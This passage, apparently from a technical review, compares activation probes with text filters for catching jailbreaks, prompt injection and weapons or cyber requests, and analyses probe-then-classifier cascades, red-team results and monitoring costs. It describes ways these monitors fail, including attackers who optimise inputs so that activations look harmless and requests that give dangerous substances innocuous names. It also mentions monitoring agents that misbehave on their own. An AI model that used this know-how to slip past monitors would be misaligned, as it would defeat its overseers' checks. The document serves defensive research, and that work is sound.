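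Kale and Vishwanath note that attackers who know about a probe can optimise their inputs so that the activations look harmless. Text filters are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and Fomin cites work in which such attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. No test covered here compares a probe with a text filter against equally well-informed attackers who spend the same effort on each, so it remains unproven that probes are harder to fool.

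### Which detector does better

| Condition | Better detector | Main limitation of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections from unfamiliar datasets, 0.4% false alarms (Fomin) | Prompt Guard 2 | Its training data may overlap with the test |
| The same, 3% to 4.4% false alarms | Probe | Llama Guard 3 and the judge weren't built for injections |
| Harmful requests, 3% false alarms | Llama Guard 3 | It specialises in such requests |
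| Injections in familiar applications (Kale and Vishwanath) | About equal | The attacks reuse fixed templates |
| Injections in new applications, old threshold | Probe | The text classifier only counts words |
| Injections in new applications, threshold from their own traffic | Text classifier | The attacks reuse fixed templates |
| Mixed cyber requests to Gemini (Kramár and colleagues) | Flash, by an uncertain margin | Only the probe had task-specific training |
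| Attempts to extract weapons information from Claude (Cunningham and colleagues) | Haiku classifier, narrowly | The attacks may have been adapted to text classifiers |
| Harmless scientific requests to Claude | Haiku classifier | The thresholds came from general chat |
| Locating harm in long agent conversations (Alfano and colleagues) | Probe | Only the probe learned from the labelling process used in the test |
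| Isolated cyber requests, few false alarms | Text monitors, narrowly | The differences are small |
| Harmless coding sessions | Text monitors | They judged whole sessions, the probe every token |
| Known jailbreaks against Gemini | Selected probe | The jailbreaks were already public |
| Automated red-team prompts against Gemini | Flash | Another probe design came close |

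## Combining probes with filters in deployed systems

A probe and a text filter tend to make different mistakes, so an operator may do better with both. The operator can run both on everything and average their scores, or build a cascade, in which the probe runs on everything and the filter runs only on what scores high on the probe.

### Averaging the scores

If the probe gives an exchange the score *s*(probe) and the filter gives it *s*(filter), the combined score is

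*s* = *α* × *s*(probe) + (1 − *α*) × *s*(filter)

where *α* is the probe's share of the decision. Take four invented exchanges, a threshold of zero and equal weights:

| Exchange | Probe | Filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Attack B | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Harmless question C | +1.5 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Harmless question D | −3 | +1.5 | −0.75 |

Each detector alone catches one attack and raises one false alarm. Averaging their scores classifies all four inputs correctly, because in each row the detector that is right has the more extreme score. Flagging every input that either detector flags would also catch both attacks, but it would block both harmless questions. If the two detectors made the same mistakes, averaging would not correct them.

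Cunningham and colleagues tested averaging on their 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information. Averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging two text classifiers helped only a little and took more compute. The researchers chose the weight *α* for each pair on the same attacks they used to report the results, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. Equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and Haiku, so this probably made little difference.

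Averaging improves accuracy but saves no money, because the filter still has to process every exchange.

### One threshold or two

In the simplest cascade, the operator sets one threshold on the probe and sends every exchange that scores above it to the filter. With the threshold at zero, attack A and question C reach the filter, but attack B does not, so the system misses it. Lowering the threshold to −2 sends all three to the filter. Averaging the probe and filter scores for those three then gives the right verdict on all four exchanges, and the filter processes only three of them.

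On real traffic the saving is much larger, because most exchanges look nothing like an attack. If the probe costs *c*(probe) per exchange, the filter costs *c*(filter), and the probe passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*(probe) + *e* × *c*(filter)

An attack that the probe misses never reaches the second-stage filter. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the filter catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A better filter can raise this to 95% at most. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms, since each one only triggers a second check.

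Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for Gemini. A prompt that scores at or below the lower one passes, and a prompt that scores at or above the upper one is flagged immediately. A language model classifies the prompts in between. This avoids running the language model on blatant attacks, but a harmless prompt that reaches the upper threshold is flagged without further review.

A first stage doesn't have to recognise harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier of a system that OpenAI described in 2025 only determines whether the content is about biology. A probe that mostly detects topic could do this job, although Schwarz's matched requests showed that it would be a very poor final classifier. The computation saved depends on how much of the customers' traffic concerns biology. If the share is 2% at a general chatbot, the more compute-intensive classifier runs on 2%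 of exchanges, whereas at a vaccine company it would run on nearly all of them.

### Anthropic's system for weapons requests

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. They also found that probes worked well as the first stage of a two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues built a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

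The first change was to the text classifier's input. The previous generation of classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and testers had found attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. For example, a request can assign innocuous names to dangerous substances, and an answer that uses those names makes sense only when read with the request. An exchange classifier reads the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the request as context each time.

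In red-teaming, this roughly halved the rate of serious failures per attempt but took 50% more computation. Attackers who disguise an exchange get less accurate answers from the model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

In the finished system, a linear probe reads every exchange while Claude is answering. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

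0.55 × *s*(probe) + 0.45 × *s*(classifier)

The system combines a cascade with a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier −2, the result is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = +0.75. The classifier can override the probe only if its score is strong enough in the opposite direction.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system's final verdict was to refuse 0.05%. For a million exchanges, that means:

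| Outcome | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Probe only, allowed | 945,000 |
| Sent to the classifier, then allowed | 54,500 |
| Sent to the classifier, then refused | 500 |

If the system refused everything that scored above the probe's threshold, there would be 55,000 refusals instead of 500. The second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags, so most of the probe's flags can be wrong without users noticing.

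Nobody knows how many of the 500 refusals per million exchanges were real attacks. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper gives it as a share of all traffic. Either way, the system refuses at most 500 harmless queries per million. Under the paper's definition, if 1 exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the system catches them all, 10 of the 500 refusals are correct and 490 are mistakes. Precision is then only 2%, but the mistakes affect fewer than 1 in 2,000 exchanges.

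### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They express computation relative to the oldest:

| System | Model it guarded | Relative computation | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
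| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The drop from 150% to 3.5% is about 40-fold, but only part of it comes from the probe. Updating the text classifier and the software around it gave a threefold reduction before any cascade was added.

Comparing the third and fourth systems shows the probe's own contribution. In the third, a small text classifier that used a third of the larger one's compute read everything and passed about 10% on to the larger one. If one run of the larger classifier counts as 1 unit of compute, the third system used an average of 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 units, 77% of it in the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the average falls to 0.055 units, the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

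On the recorded attacks, a probe cascade beat running the Haiku classifier on everything, with 100 times less computation. In production, where 5.5% of traffic goes to the classifier, the cascade uses about 18 times less, which is a better guide to what an operator would save. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

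The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. The version of the old system in the table had a rate of 0.073%, and the two systems without a probe refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced the compute the safeguard needs, but these figures don't show that it reduced refusals.

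### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

For the red-teaming, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which they discovered after 30 hours. None found an attack that got answers to all eight questions.

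This is a strong result for the system but weak evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors. If testers had found vulnerabilities at the oldest system's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found one or none 48% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't, so the true uncertainty is greater.

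The result also depends on who is attacking. Paid testers in the bounty programme found no attack that bypassed the earlier cascade of two text classifiers and got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected cyber probe with Gemini 2.5 models. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone.

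It may seem odd that a cascade can beat its more expensive member. Suppose the probe is confident about 920 of 1,000 prompts and unsure about 80, and the two detectors make these errors:

| | Errors on 920 clear prompts | Errors on 80 unclear prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Language model | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Cascade | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The cascade uses the better detector for each group. Sending the clear prompts to the language model as well would bring the errors back up to 26. In the Gemini results, the error likewise falls and then rises as the language model handles more prompts.

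Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, the cascade would be sending only about 2% of them to Flash. As a second stage, Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

The error bars are wide, and most of the points on the curves overlap. The researchers also plotted the curves by trying thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because only one parameter varied, but the best point on such a curve will look a little better than it would on new prompts. The cascade likely does better than Flash, but it seems safe to conclude only that it does about as well for far less money.

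Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. The error rates above come from research datasets, so they don't measure how the deployed probes perform. The cascade also checks only prompts, so it can't stop an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

### How much of the protection comes from the probe

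A supplier that adds a probe usually changes other things at the same time, especially the model. If a new model with a probe resists more attacks than an old model without one, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

The red-team results for Claude have this problem because, between the third and fourth systems, Anthropic replaced the first-stage text classifier with a probe and also changed the guarded model from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter far more than the model for the whole system's robustness. That is plausible for these attacks, but the rates in the table are still for complete systems. The recorded attacks are better evidence of the probe's effect, because every detector scored the same exchanges. On those attacks, adding the probe to the Haiku classifier did help.

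The first generation of classifiers allows a more direct comparison. Anthropic reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without them and 4.4% of the time with them. Those were text classifiers, so the result is evidence about filters and not about probes.

Replaying recorded attacks on Beam isolates the effect of the Iris probe. The model was the same with and without it, so the probe caused the whole drop in unflagged successes, at least against attackers who can't react to it.

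The evidence is thinner for prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs, but this doesn't show how many attacks the probes stop. Measuring that would require attacking the same model with the probe on and off, and letting the attacker adapt both times. The closest test is Dong and colleagues' experiment with reminders, in which most of the protection came from the reminder, not the probe.

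### Other systems in use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own agents in internal traffic. Activation probes form "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. The system is meant to detect agents that misbehave on their own, which is a different problem from injections and hazardous requests, but it is also a cascade, with more stages.

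In November 2026, Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training activation classifiers for safety. Alfano and colleagues summarise the design as a small network applied to each token, followed by attention pooling in which older tokens gradually lose weight, with one label per turn. They trained a probe with similar attention pooling on their own data. At the 5% setting, it caught 88.4% of harmful chunks and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, while Iris caught 93.1% and flagged 10.8%. They caution that their probe tests a related design and doesn't reproduce OpenAI's system.

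In October 2026, outside the largest laboratories, Lubana and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire described cyber monitors for the open-weight model Kimi K3. Their work includes connecting a probe to the software that serves the model, but Lubana's team hasn't released that part, according to Alfano and colleagues.

In addition to using probes and separate filters, Anthropic has Claude judge each conversation right after it responds, as described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The software appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, how urgently a person should review it, and why. Claude reuses the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so the only extra work is processing the instruction and generating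 a few words of output.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is too many to refuse, though the flagged conversations can still be ranked for review. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. However, an attacker who has manipulated Claude's answer may also have influenced its judgement of that answer.

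### After an alarm

Refusal is the least selective response to an alarm. When a monitor checks an answer as the model generates it, a single alarm can cut off the rest of the answer, so the operator needs either a very low false-positive rate or a second stage to confirm the alarm.

An operator can also redirect the model and let it continue. Alfano and colleagues designed Iris for this. An alarm on a harmful request would trigger steering towards a safe response, and the score should then drop so that the refusal or harmless help can reach the user. Iris's alarms on apparently harmless chunks in harmful conversations suggest that the score may not always drop. For agents, the software can hold back a suspicious tool call and have the model generate another. The probe-triggered reminder against prompt injection similarly lets the model continue, with a warning instead of a block.

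Asking the user to confirm an action makes sense for an injection, because the user is the victim. If an email has told an agent to change a payee, the user can immediately say whether they intended the change. Asking is pointless for a hazardous request, because the user is the one seeking help with an attack. If the questions are too frequent, people also start approving actions without reading them. Operators would do best to ask only about actions that are hard to undo.

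The slowest response is to record the alarm for a person or another model to examine later. Self-assessment suits this use because it comes after the answer. This review can't stop the answer that raised the alarm, but it can reveal a pattern across many conversations and lead to a suspended account. Recording the alarm also gives an attacker less feedback than a refusal does.

### What serving a probe costs

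The Iris probe adds roughly 700,000 arithmetic operations per token to Beam's about 46 billion, an increase of about 0.0015%.

Alfano and colleagues measured the real cost on a benchmark of agent work, with Beam running on four NVIDIA B300 processors. Users received each token only after the probe had scored it. At 64 simultaneous users, the results were:

| Arrangement | Processors | Loss of total output | Output per processor, relative to no probe |
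|---|---|---|---|
| Probe shares a processor with Beam | 4 | 4.8% | about 95% |
| Probe has its own processor | 5 | 0.6% | about 80% |

The last column follows from the others, since five processors with the probe produce 99.4% of what four produced without it. The 0.6% drop in output does not include most of the overhead, which is the fifth processor itself, since it adds nothing to the output. Sharing is more efficient for this setup. A separate processor could make sense if an operator needs Beam to run at full speed or can use one processor to score the traffic of several copies of the model.

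Sharing also raised the median time until the first token arrived from 288 to 385 milliseconds. At other numbers of users, from one upwards, sharing reduced output by at most 8%. Each figure is an average of only two 20-minute runs.

The measured loss is thousands of times larger than the number of operations per token would suggest, so an operator who budgets from that number will underestimate it. Alfano and colleagues attribute the delay to scheduling and to holding tokens back until they are scored. The probe still adds much less overhead than a second language model that reads everything.

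### Who can use a probe

Software for attaching a probe to an open-weight model is becoming easier to obtain. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for connecting Iris to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open programs for serving language models. The probe works only with Beam and one cyber policy. An operator with a different model or different rules has to collect labels and train a new probe, whereas a prompted text filter needs only a new prompt. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that accept a description of what to detect in future work.

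A probe protects only the copies of a model whose operators choose to run it. This matters little for prompt injection, since operators want to protect their own users. It is a serious limit for hazardous requests, because someone who downloads the weights to misuse them will leave the probe out.

Customers of closed models depend on the supplier's probe and can't adjust its threshold. A hospital that sends many harmless questions about pathogens must accept the false-alarm rate that the supplier's setting produces on its traffic, unless the supplier offers an exemption. Customers can still add a text filter, and can also run the conversation through an open-weight model that has an exposure probe, as Dong and colleagues did with other agents' conversations.

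A customer could also imitate self-assessment without access to activations, by asking the model about the conversation so far in one more message. This would probably cost the customer more than it costs Anthropic, depending on what the supplier charges for text the model has already processed. The customer would also have to test how reliable the answers are.
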